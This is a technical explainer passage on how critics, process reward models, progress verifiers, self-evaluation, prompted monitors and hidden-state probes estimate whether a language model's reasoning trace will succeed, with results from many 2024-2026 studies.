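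Such targets average out to $V$ only over many traces that share a prefix. A prefix of a few hundred tokens will almost never occur twice, so the critic has to learn from similar prefixes instead. How well the critic generalizes determines whether it learns to distinguish the text before a mistake from the text after it.

Training on every prefix can work better than training on complete solutions alone. Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models on GSM8K to compare a verifier that predicted correctness after every token with one that predicted it only at the end. The token-level verifier learned more slowly at first because its task was harder and noisier. It later overtook the solution-level verifier and was still improving late in training, when the solution-level verifier had begun to overfit. They argue that predicting the value at every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning, while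 a verifier that scores only complete solutions can memorize the right final answers.

However, the solution-level verifier performed about as well as the token-level one once they added dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to limit memorization. Much of the token-level verifier's advantage may therefore have come from resistance to overfitting. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, and suspected that verifiers often rely on coarse cues.

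### What a critic does in reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard reinforcement learning method that uses a critic. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The policy writes traces for a batch of problems.
2. A checker gives each trace a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The critic estimates the value of every prefix.
4. The trainer computes an *advantage* for each token, which measures how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point.
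5. The trainer makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how far any probability can move in one round.
6. The trainer updates the critic on the new outcomes.

The trainer can compute the advantage in step 4 by subtracting the critic's estimate from the final outcome, $R - v_t$, or by taking the change in the estimate across the token, $v_{t+1} - v_t$. A setting called $\lambda$ blends the two, with $\lambda = 1$ giving the first and $\lambda = 0$ the second. If the critic were exact, both would have the same average for a given prefix and next token.

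The $\sin^2 x = 0$ trace shows how a critic can misdirect training when it gets the direction of a change in value wrong. If the false claim counts as one step, and the true value falls from 0.995 to 0.003 across it before the trace fails, then with exact values and $\lambda = 1$ the claim gets an advantage of $-0.995$ and the text just after it gets $-0.003$. Nearly all the penalty falls on the mistake. The PPO critic instead predicted a rise of 0.036. If its estimate went from 0.600 to 0.636, the claim would get $-0.600$ and the following text $-0.636$, so the mistake would get a slightly smaller penalty than the text after it. With $\lambda = 0$, the claim would get $+0.036$, and training would make it more likely.

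The harm is less serious at $\lambda = 1$ than this example suggests, because the critic's estimate is then only a baseline that depends on the text before the token. Subtracting a wrong baseline makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change their average, so averaging over enough traces corrects for it. At lower values of $\lambda$, the critic's errors become part of the training signal, and collecting more traces doesn't remove them.

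Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a model without a critic. It samples several traces per problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each trace's reward, giving every token in a trace the same advantage. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) report that open-source projects largely switched to such methods after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO. They list the reasons as lower memory use, simpler code and avoiding unreliable value estimates.

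They also tested when a critic is worth having. With Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few traces. At 1,024 traces per update, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most heavily on its critic, but only matched the variants that gave more weight to the actual outcome. With Qwen3.5-4B on long tasks in a computer terminal, GRPO needed 2,048 traces per update to match PPO. You would expect this if critics reduce noise but add errors that larger batches can't remove. Their critics also had access to information that the policy lacked (in mathematics, the reference answer and a worked solution), so the results don't measure how well a critic can forecast from the trace alone.

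### Tests against sampled continuations

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared a PPO critic's estimates for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems with the success rate of 256 continuations from each reasoning step. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that rate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% over training.

Some of the errors come from the reference measurement. With 256 continuations, even a perfect estimate would miss the 0.05 margin about 12% of the time at $V = 0.5$. But averages of nine continuations fell within the margin 70% to 90% of the time. An average of nine rarely lands that close to an intermediate value, so most steps probably had values near 0 or 1. The critic therefore often failed on steps where the policy was almost certain to succeed or fail. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that it rated many hopeless prefixes as promising.

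They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance (20%). Many steps barely affect the probability of success, so some of these choices must have been close to ties. But near-ties can't fully explain the critic's poor result, because the averages over nine continuations were highest for the best step far more often.

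The critic's errors grew later in the trace, while those of the sampled estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, whereas later steps are more varied. This is a problem for forecasting, because the later text should contain more evidence about the outcome.

None of this showed up in the usual check on a critic, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that its estimates account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9, which looks healthy. A critic can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, and clearly succeeding traces from clearly failing ones, without ranking the possible next steps correctly.

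More accurate values helped training. VinePPO replaces the critic's value estimates with the average outcome of nine continuations and otherwise leaves PPO unchanged. It matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time for RhoMath 1.1B and two-thirds of the time for DeepSeekMath 7B, even though each training round took longer.

Newer critics have the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested a critic for Qwen3-8B-Base at five checkpoints during PPO training. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight traces for each of 64 training problems, and they sampled 128 continuations at nine positions in each trace. Between neighbouring positions, the critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the measured success rate 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Sampling noise makes the direction of small changes hard to measure, which would pull any critic's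 agreement rate towards 50%, but it doesn't explain a rate below that.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the critic's estimates for Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed within a trace while the measured success rate rose and fell sharply. Over training, the critic got better at telling successful traces from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each trace. The researchers call this *value flattening*.

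### Why the estimates come out flat

Part of the explanation that Li and colleagues give is in the loss itself. Let $\bar v$ be the average estimate over a trace. Because the target is the same everywhere,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second term is the variance of the estimates within the trace, so the loss penalizes any movement.

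Even with that penalty, an exact critic can have a lower loss than one whose estimates stay flat. In the earlier example, $V$ starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 with probability 0.4 or to 0.3 with probability 0.6. Over those two positions, an exact critic has an expected loss of 0.22, of which 0.015 is the variance term. A critic that stays at 0.5 has no variance but a loss of 0.25. Movement lowers the exact critic's loss because it brings the average estimate closer to the outcome. Until a critic's estimates separate good steps from bad ones, however, any movement adds to the loss. Critics with flat estimates are therefore probably stuck at this stage rather than at the minimum of the loss.

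Li and colleagues also point out that neighbouring prefixes differ by one token and produce nearly identical updates. Training on thousands of them mostly repeats the same update and makes nearby estimates more alike. They therefore apply the loss at only three well-separated positions in each trace. This reduced the mean squared error, measured against sampled continuations, by 36% at 30% of the way through the trace, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. The policies trained with this critic also did better on mathematics.

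Wang and colleagues changed the critic's output instead. Their critic, TPPO, builds on the log-odds update from earlier: it outputs a change $f_i$ in the log-odds of success at each token and adds these up:

$$v_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a probability. The first output sets the starting estimate from the question.

The critic still trains only on the final outcome, but each output now affects every later estimate. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient for $f_i$ is

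$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}(v_t - R),$$

so each token's output learns from the errors from that point on. Nothing guarantees that the learned changes match the true ones, because many different sequences of changes can fit the same outcomes.

To isolate the effect of the new design, Wang and colleagues trained critics for the same fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics. A standard critic with the same loss got the direction of change right 50.70% of the time, and the cumulative critic 52.71%, with slightly overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Counting only changes larger than one standard error raised these figures to just 51.14% and 53.94%, so neither critic would score much higher against a less noisy reference.

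The task scores improved far more. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, training with TPPO gave a higher average score than ordinary PPO, by 8.4 points for Qwen3-8B-Base (45.9% versus 37.5%) and 7.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. In these runs the ordinary critic got worse over time, so TPPO's lead in directional accuracy grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points. Small improvements can also add up over many updates, and at $\lambda = 1$ a critic helps when its estimates are at about the right level, even if it often misses the direction. TPPO's estimates were closer to the sampled ones than the ordinary critic's throughout AIME traces.

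Wang and colleagues also report that advantages computed with TPPO had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, when $R$ is 0 or 1, $R - v_t$ has the same sign for every estimate strictly between 0 and 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish good estimates in that range from poor ones. It mainly detects estimates outside the range, which an ordinary critic can produce and TPPO can't. The measure also depends on how many prefixes had continuations that all matched the outcome, since the reference advantage for those prefixes is exactly zero.

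The task results are good evidence that TPPO is a better training method, but it is still only slightly better than a coin flip at predicting whether the next stretch of reasoning will help or hurt.

### Critics that reason or compare attempts

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that a single pass through a network may not be enough computation to estimate $V$. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6B to 14B parameters to predict whether Qwen3-8B-Base would succeed, and the larger critics were no more accurate. Their supporting result from complexity theory concerns worst cases as problems grow, so it doesn't show that a single pass is inadequate for ordinary mathematics problems.

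Shan and colleagues' alternative, GenAC, is a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution before scoring it from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. They first trained the critic on example analyses by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the actual outcomes.

The second stage was essential. GPT-5 itself had a mean squared error of 0.129 on this task, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B critic. A strong model can follow the mathematics and still predict poorly how often a particular weaker model will finish it correctly. Removing the information about the policy raised GPT-5's error to 0.164 and the critic's to 0.058.

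GenAC was better than an ordinary critic at choosing among possible next steps, though far from reliable. It picked the best of two steps 71.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary critic, and the best of eight 33.2%, compared with 20.4%. Guessing would give 50% and 12.5%. The policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC and 50.4% with an ordinary critic. Each round of training took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO.

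*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The marks show roughly how often the policy solves the problem, and the attempts show which approaches worked or failed. With up to 32 attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the prediction loss by about 10%. Giving the critic the correct answer helped less, presumably because the answer doesn't show how the policy tends to go wrong.

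The critic's input must exclude the outcome of the trace being evaluated. When Manvi and colleagues included the outcome, the training loss fell to zero because the critic copied it. Every advantage $R - v_t$ would then be zero, so the policy would have no training signal.

In a small test against continuations, the mean squared error for the middle third of traces was 0.12 with the extra attempts and 0.29 without them. The second figure is very poor, since always answering 0.5 can't give an error above 0.25. The more convincing evidence comes from training at $\lambda = 0$, where the critic's changes are the main learning signal. Here are the scores on AIME 2025 after training on 1,024 traces:

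| Critic | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| With other attempts in context | 16.56% | 29.27% |

Relying on value changes made the policy much worse with the standard critic, but gave the best result of any method tested when the critic had the extra attempts. That result beat GRPO's 18.96%, although the critic also benefited from marked attempts that GRPO didn't use. The experiment tested one small model, and the critic stayed fixed during training.

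This approach is hard to apply to forecasting on new problems. Someone has to know the right answer to mark the other attempts, and anyone who knows it can also check the finished trace.

### When long traces start to succeed

A critic also has to keep up with a policy that changes during training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, measured such a change in Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model trained on mathematics, science and other reasoning tasks. Among traces longer than 24,000 tokens, 5.0% were correct under the initial policy and 61.8% were correct after 1,600 training updates.

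That group includes every trace that continues past 24,000 tokens, so those shares are also the average $V$ at that point. A critic trained on the initial policy can reduce its loss just by learning that long traces fail. That holds for the initial policy, but it underestimates the later policy's average chance of success by 57 percentage points.

The effect on training depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate falls as the trace gets longer, so the tokens that extend it get negative advantages even when the extra reasoning leads to a correct answer. This discourages long traces that have begun to succeed. At $\lambda = 1$, a success after 24,000 tokens gets an advantage of 0.95 instead of the 0.38 that an accurate estimate would give, and a failure gets $-0.05$ instead of $-0.62$. The errors cancel on average, but the mean squared advantage rises from 0.24 to 0.56, which makes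 learning noisier.

Shen and colleagues therefore pretrained their critic on traces from policies of different strengths, so that the data included both successful and failed long traces. Early in training, this critic predicted outcomes better than one pretrained only on the initial policy's traces. The second critic narrowed the gap as it learned from new traces, and the two runs ended with average benchmark scores of 80.8 and 79.9. The first critic was also pretrained on at least five times as many traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much the variety itself helped.

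When a weak and a strong policy produce similar prefixes, a critic trained on traces from both learns an average of their success rates, which may be wrong for both. Continued training on the current policy's traces corrects this, but a saved critic used later with an updated model doesn't get that correction.

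## Verifiers that read the text so far

A process reward model (PRM) can score solutions from any source, unlike a critic, which is trained alongside one policy in a single training run. However, the PRM's only input is the text of the solution.

In the standard layout, described by Li and colleagues, software splits the solution into steps, usually at blank lines, and inserts a special marker after each one. The PRM processes the question and solution and outputs a score at every marker. As with a value head, each score depends only on the text before it, so one pass over a finished solution scores every prefix.

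To build one, Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, started from language models already tuned for mathematics. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a single number, and trained the models to match that number to a label for each step. They dropped every step after the first wrong one from the training data. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also labels only the position of the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" would mean for a later step that builds on a mistake.

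### Two targets under one name

A PRM learns to estimate eventual success when its training labels come from sampled continuations, and to find errors when they come from checks of each step. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier estimates success, and Qwen's released PRMs look for the first error. PRMs from Skywork, another AI developer, behave more like success estimators. Zhang and colleagues found that Skywork's 7B PRM gave its lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The *Math-Shepherd* verifier did the same, and Qwen's PRMs did this much less often. Zhang and colleagues consider this a sign that a PRM has degenerated into an answer checker. It is partly expected of a success estimator, though, because a failing solution's chance of success is lowest once the wrong answer has been written.

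*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the error-finding target so that a prefix is wrong if it contains any error, which means adding text can never make it right again. The success probability, however, can rise again after an error.

For example, suppose a model has to count the pens in 3 boxes of 8 plus 5 loose ones. It makes a slip that this policy catches about 60% of the time, and this time it does catch it. Reasonable scores would be:

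| Step | Chance of eventual success | Chance that this step is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24 pens in boxes | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 24 + 5 = 28 pens in total | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Check: 24 + 5 is 29, not 28 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The answer is 29 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Both columns are accurate. Xie and colleagues would call the 0.60 a false positive, because a wrong step gets credit for a later correction, but 0.60 is still the correct forecast for this policy.

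The last number in the success column is the right score for the whole solution. That number, 0.99, takes both the slip and its repair into account, while the minimum, 0.60, is the estimated chance of success before the repair. The minimum also works badly on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 20% of the time, every attempt starts with a value near 0.2, so even a perfect solution has a low minimum. Multiplying the scores is no better, because each one already accounts for all the steps after it.

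In the other column, the last score describes only the last step, while the minimum and the product (both 0.03) still reflect the slip. Zhang and colleagues used each rule to choose the best of eight solutions. The last score worked better for PRMs trained on sampled continuations, and the minimum and product worked better for those trained on steps checked by people or a language model.

You can use a success estimator's last score directly as a forecast, at least for the policy used to produce its labels. To turn an error detector's minimum score into a forecast, you also need to know how often the policy recovers from errors and how often it fails after a sound start.

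### Success labels as error detectors

Human labels beat success labels at finding errors in the comparison described earlier, but the gap depends heavily on difficulty. Zhang and colleagues trained three 7B PRMs and tested them on ProcessBench, which draws on several problem sets. Two of them are GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

| Source of labels | GSM8K, F1 | OlympiadBench, F1 | OlympiadBench, errors located | OlympiadBench, sound solutions passed |
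|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 74.0 | 19.4 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language model judge | 60.9 | 39.4 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People | 68.2 | 50.7 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

Success labels were the best of the three on GSM8K and by far the worst on olympiad problems, where the PRM flagged errors in most of the sound solutions. The threshold below which a score counts as an error is probably part of the reason. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows the usual procedure of setting this threshold on GSM8K. A sound prefix might have a 95% chance of success on GSM8K but only a 20% chance on an olympiad problem, so the PRM flags the olympiad prefix. In faulty solutions, it also flags a step before the one that contains the error.

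But this can't be the full explanation, because a PRM trained on the original *Math-Shepherd* data had the opposite problem on OlympiadBench. It passed 93.8% of sound solutions but located only 7.4% of errors.

The comparison with the language model judge is the best controlled, because both PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions and only the labels differed. The judge's labels gave an average F1 of 46.5 and the success labels 40.1. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that subset did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Qwen's released PRMs, trained on data filtered this way, reached F1 scores of 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B), compared with 42.1 for Skywork's 7B PRM.

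Some of these failures don't matter for forecasting. ProcessBench includes solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Averaged over its four problem sets, Skywork's 7B PRM located the error in 27.8% of these solutions and Qwen's 7B PRM in 53.9%. A forecaster should give such solutions a high score by the end, because their final answers are correct.

Jia and colleagues tried to train a PRM to detect errors using only final outcomes. They treated a solution as wrong if any of its prefixes was wrong, and at first used the highest error probability among the prefixes as the prediction for the whole solution. The PRM learned to assess the last prefix and gave a meaningless constant for all earlier ones, which would make it useless as an early warning. They fixed this by averaging the error probabilities $p_t$ with weights proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$, so that every prefix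 affects the loss. Here $\alpha$ controls how much extra weight goes to the prefixes with the highest error probabilities. With a 7B model, this gave an F1 of 40.2, the highest among the methods they tested that use no human step labels, but well below the 56.5 from human labels.

In a separate test with a 4B model, a solution counted as wrong if people had found any error in it, regardless of its final answer. With these labels, the method nearly matched training on every step label. This suggests that final answers are a poor guide to whether the steps were sound, and that this matters more than the missing step labels.

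### Harder solutions

*Reasoning Jury* (2026) considers two of ProcessBench's four problem sets effectively saturated and warns that newer models may have seen the benchmark's problems in training. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in them. The mathematicians also marked a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake.

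When asked to find the first error, Qwen's 72B PRM scored 37.3, about half its ProcessBench score, and Skywork's 7B PRM scored 8.4. GPT-5, which can reason before it gives a verdict, scored 69.7. Pandit and colleagues compare these scores with 50, the score for being right half the time on both sound and faulty solutions. Guessing would score lower than that, because a guesser would have to pick the exact step from an average of about nine. The 72B PRM scored higher (64.9) when it only had to decide whether a solution contained any error, so it often detected that something was wrong without locating it.

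The weaker language models failed mostly by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and 2.5 here. More reasoning helped. When grading every step, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its low reasoning setting and 74.6 at its high one. A majority vote over several quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

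### Progress under another policy

A success estimate reflects both how good the latest step was and how promising the prefix already looked. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. The distinction matters in beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, samples several next steps from each, and retains the highest-scoring results. In one of the paper's examples, a step taken from a strong prefix lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker prefix raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks only by estimated success can keep the harmful step and discard the useful one.

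Their *process advantage verifier* (PAV) predicts the change in success probability across a step. It measures this change under a different policy, the *prover*. If $s$ is the prefix before the step and $s'$ the prefix after it, the search ranks candidates by

$$V^{\pi}(s') + \alpha\,[\,V^{\mu}(s') - V^{\mu}(s)\,],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy writing the solution, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress.

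A second policy helps because the first may be a poor measuring instrument. If $\pi$ fails from almost everywhere, all of its values are near zero and good steps look like bad ones. A very strong prover has the opposite problem, since it succeeds from almost everywhere. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers in between. One option is to let $\pi$ make $K$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is any, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-V^\pi)^K$. The table shows how far apart two candidate steps would then be:

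| Values under $\pi$ after the two steps | Gap, $K=1$ | Gap, $K=4$ | Gap, $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | under 0.001 |

Four attempts nearly triple the gap on the harder problem and preserve most of it on the easier one, where 32 attempts erase it. In beam search with Gemma 2B on MATH problems, $K=4$ also worked better than 2 or 32. A weaker prover can help a stronger policy. Gemma 9B was a better prover for Gemma 27B than the 27B model was for itself.

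Across the three Gemma sizes, beam search with PAVs was over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with an outcome verifier, for the same compute. These methods differ in how they search as well as how they score. In a closer comparison, using beam search for both methods on the 9B model, PAVs were eight times as compute-efficient as ranking by success alone. Setlur and colleagues also used PAVs in reinforcement learning, which improved test accuracy by more than 7% over training on outcomes only.

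A PAV's output is not a forecast, because the martingale rule doesn't apply to the prover. The prover didn't write the text, so its chance of success can drift steadily up or down as the solution grows. For this reason, Setlur and colleagues still use the ordinary success estimate to choose the final answer.

PAV labels take a lot of compute to produce because they need continuations from two policies. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, trained PRMs based on Qwen3-4B-Base and found that PAV labels required generating 2.4 times as many tokens as ordinary success labels. Using the PRMs to choose among solutions to MATH-500 problems gave 47.2% accuracy with PAV labels and 45.4% with success labels.

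They also propose a label that takes much less compute. It is the rise in the model's log-probability of the correct answer after a step, minus the average rise for several wrong answers. Compared with sampling continuations, this cut labelling time by 84% and generated tokens by 98%, and the resulting PRMs did better on tests of step checking. The method still needs an answer key. It also measures how likely the model is to give the answer immediately, which is closer to a forced answer than to $V$.

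### Asking a language model

A language model can also judge its own unfinished responses, without a separate verifier. Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this. They appended the question "Would you do better if you started over?" and used the probability of "No", relative to "Yes", as the score. This takes one extra token, because the model has already processed the response while writing it.

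For training, the model wrote pairs of responses to 50,000 real user prompts, and an existing reward model scored them. About 40% of the pairs were ties. Responses that won or tied got the label "No", and those that lost got "Yes". Manvi and colleagues added copies of the same responses cut off at random points, so that the model also learned to predict the label partway through a response.

The target differs from $V$ in an important way. Suppose responses are simply right or wrong, with $V_0$ the chance of success from the question alone and $V_t$ the chance from the current prefix. A restart does better only if the current attempt fails and the new one succeeds, so the ideal score is

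$$1 - V_0\,(1 - V_t).$$

The score is 0.98 on a nearly hopeless problem where $V_0 = V_t = 0.02$. It is only 0.62 on an easy problem where an attempt has gone somewhat wrong, with $V_0 = 0.95$ and $V_t = 0.6$. The attempt that will almost certainly fail gets the higher score because a restart would almost certainly fail too. The score is therefore useful for allocating attempts, but misleading as a forecast of whether an attempt will be correct.

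Manvi and colleagues tested early pruning on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's responses to general prompts with GPT-4's. Choosing the best of 16 full responses won 33.8% of comparisons, up from 21.2% with a single response. Stopping the lowest-scoring 75% after 128 tokens still won 33.2% and reduced the tokens per prompt from 7,259 to 3,220. On GSM8K, choosing the best of 16 raised accuracy from 84.2% to 91.0%. They scored only complete responses there, so these experiments don't show how well the model can judge unfinished solutions to math problems.

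General-purpose models can also verify reasoning without special training. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the model writes out a check of each step and then identifies the first wrong one. Most tests give the model the whole solution, which a forecaster doesn't have yet.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models find errors when they read a whole trace and when they read it one step at a time with the later steps hidden. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Eight models, some overlapping with these three, then checked the solutions under both conditions. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of sound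 traces passed. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Average over eight monitors | Whole trace | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| First error located exactly | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Faulty traces missed | 0.383 | 0.422 |

Yeadon and colleagues caution that the two conditions differed in both cost and information. The stepwise version hid the later text, split up the trace and asked for a separate decision at every step. Flagging one step was enough to flag the whole trace, so false alarms could accumulate. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it will flag about 40% of sound ten-step traces.

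However, judging from the averages, monitors passed about 65% of sound traces in both conditions, so nearly all of the difference came from missed errors rather than false alarms. One plausible reason is that later steps often expose an earlier mistake, for instance by reaching an absurd result.

Individual monitors also varied widely around these averages. Given the whole trace, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.528. Fable 5 also passed 96.7% of sound traces when it worked one step at a time, so a strong monitor can judge each step separately and still raise few false alarms.

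Even a perfect error detector would mispredict the outcome of some of these traces. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step, so the detector would wrongly predict failure for 16% of them. In eight of those 24, the model had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. Earlier in a trace, the detector is also likely to wrongly predict success, because the error that leads to a wrong answer may not have happened yet.

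### Choosing a verifier

All of these methods need the policy's actual reasoning, so a summary or a hidden chain of thought is not enough. They differ in the labels they need and in the cost of each check:

| Verifier | Question it answers | Labels for training | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-trained PRM | Will the policy finish correctly from here? | Final answers, usually from many sampled continuations | One pass through a separate model |
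| Error-finding PRM | Has the reasoning gone wrong yet? | Step checks by people or a strong model | One pass through a separate model |
| PAV | Did this step help the prover? | Continuations from the prover before and after each step | One pass, plus a success estimate |
| Self-evaluation | Would a restart do better? | Scored pairs of the policy's own responses | One token, with access to the running model |
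| Prompted language model | Is there an error in this text? | None | A written analysis each time |

A success-trained PRM is the best fit for forecasting whether a trace will succeed, provided its labels come from the policy you want to monitor. A downloaded PRM usually reflects older and weaker policies, so its scores need checking against fresh outcomes before you use them as probabilities. An error-finding PRM or a prompted model is better when the reasoning itself must be sound, as in a proof, where there may be no final answer to check. Prompting is the easiest way to start, but the computation adds up on long traces. If the software can't reuse earlier computation, checking a ten-step solution after every step means processing 5.5 times the solution's length, plus the tokens the verifier writes.

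## Probes on the model's internal activations

A verifier has to process the text again with a second model. The policy has already done a lot of computation on that text while writing it, and a *probe* makes use of the results. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, typically several dozen, and each layer produces an updated version of the vector $h_t$. These vectors are the model's *hidden states*, or activations. The simplest probe takes one of them and outputs

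$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability. This is nearly the same formula as a value head, but training a probe adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the policy unchanged. With 4,096 entries in $h_t$, that means fitting 4,097 numbers.

### Building a probe

To train a probe, you first collect traces from the model you want to monitor, using its usual sampling settings and token budget. The budget affects which traces are labelled correct. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6B model that runs its layers four times per token. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of its GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on the shorter traces would mostly have learned to predict whether the model would run out of tokens.

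Probes usually read the hidden states at the end of a sentence or step, and there is some evidence for this choice. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) found that the last token of a step affected their probe's score for that step more than any other token about 40% of the time. The position must not depend on whether the final answer is correct. In one GSM8K test, Kirin cut each trace at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, so the length of the remaining text carried information about the outcome. If the score is meant as a forecast, the cut also has to come before the model states its answer. On a set of synthetic logic questions, Kirin found that 56% of readable answers stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line.

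Studies differ on the best layer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and generally got the best results from the middle layers, around 11 to 17. Choosing the best layer is part of fitting the probe, so it should be done on validation data. Afzal and colleagues compared layers on their test set of 1,000 examples, where sampling error alone is about 1.5 percentage points, so their best-layer scores are probably slightly too high.

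The labels determine what the probe predicts. The simplest method labels every position in a trace with the trace's outcome, as with a critic. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using 144,000 traces from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. They prove that the ideal probe's output under this labeling equals $V$ only if the hidden states retain everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome.

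They also trained a probe on success rates from sampled continuations, mostly eight per prefix, using failed traces that the model could still have rescued at the start. Its mean absolute error was larger than the error from always predicting zero. That comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because mean absolute error favours predictions near the median and many of the measured rates were zero. Still, training on continuation labels didn't produce accurate predictions in this experiment.

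Then you split the data by question, so that all attempts at a question are in either the training set or the test set. If you instead assign attempts at random, with four per question and 80% going to training, about 99% of the test attempts will have at least one other attempt at the same question in the training set. The probe can then identify the question and predict the outcome from how the training attempts at it usually ended. Kirin reports that such a leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

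A linear probe is often enough when you read it at a natural stopping point. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried linear and two-layer probes on 24 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they kept the smallest of the ten most accurate probes, which was linear in 15 cases.

A linear probe can fail badly at arbitrary points in a trace. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose. Averaged over positions, a linear probe was right 31.85% of the time and an *attention probe* 87.98%. An attention probe gives each token's hidden state a learned weight and classifies the weighted average, so it can draw on a few informative tokens earlier in the text.

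Right and wrong answers are rarely equally common, so researchers often give one class extra weight in training or sample equal numbers of both. Either choice changes the probabilities. If successes count $c$ times as much as failures, the ideal output $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,\frac{V}{1-V}.$$

Afzal and colleagues balanced their data so that half the answers were correct, although Llama solved only 22% of the olympiad problems they drew on. In that case, balancing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.5, so a probe output of 0.70 would correspond to a real chance of about 0.40. The ranking doesn't change, but anyone who uses the output as a probability has to correct for the balancing.

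### What a probe adds to simpler signals

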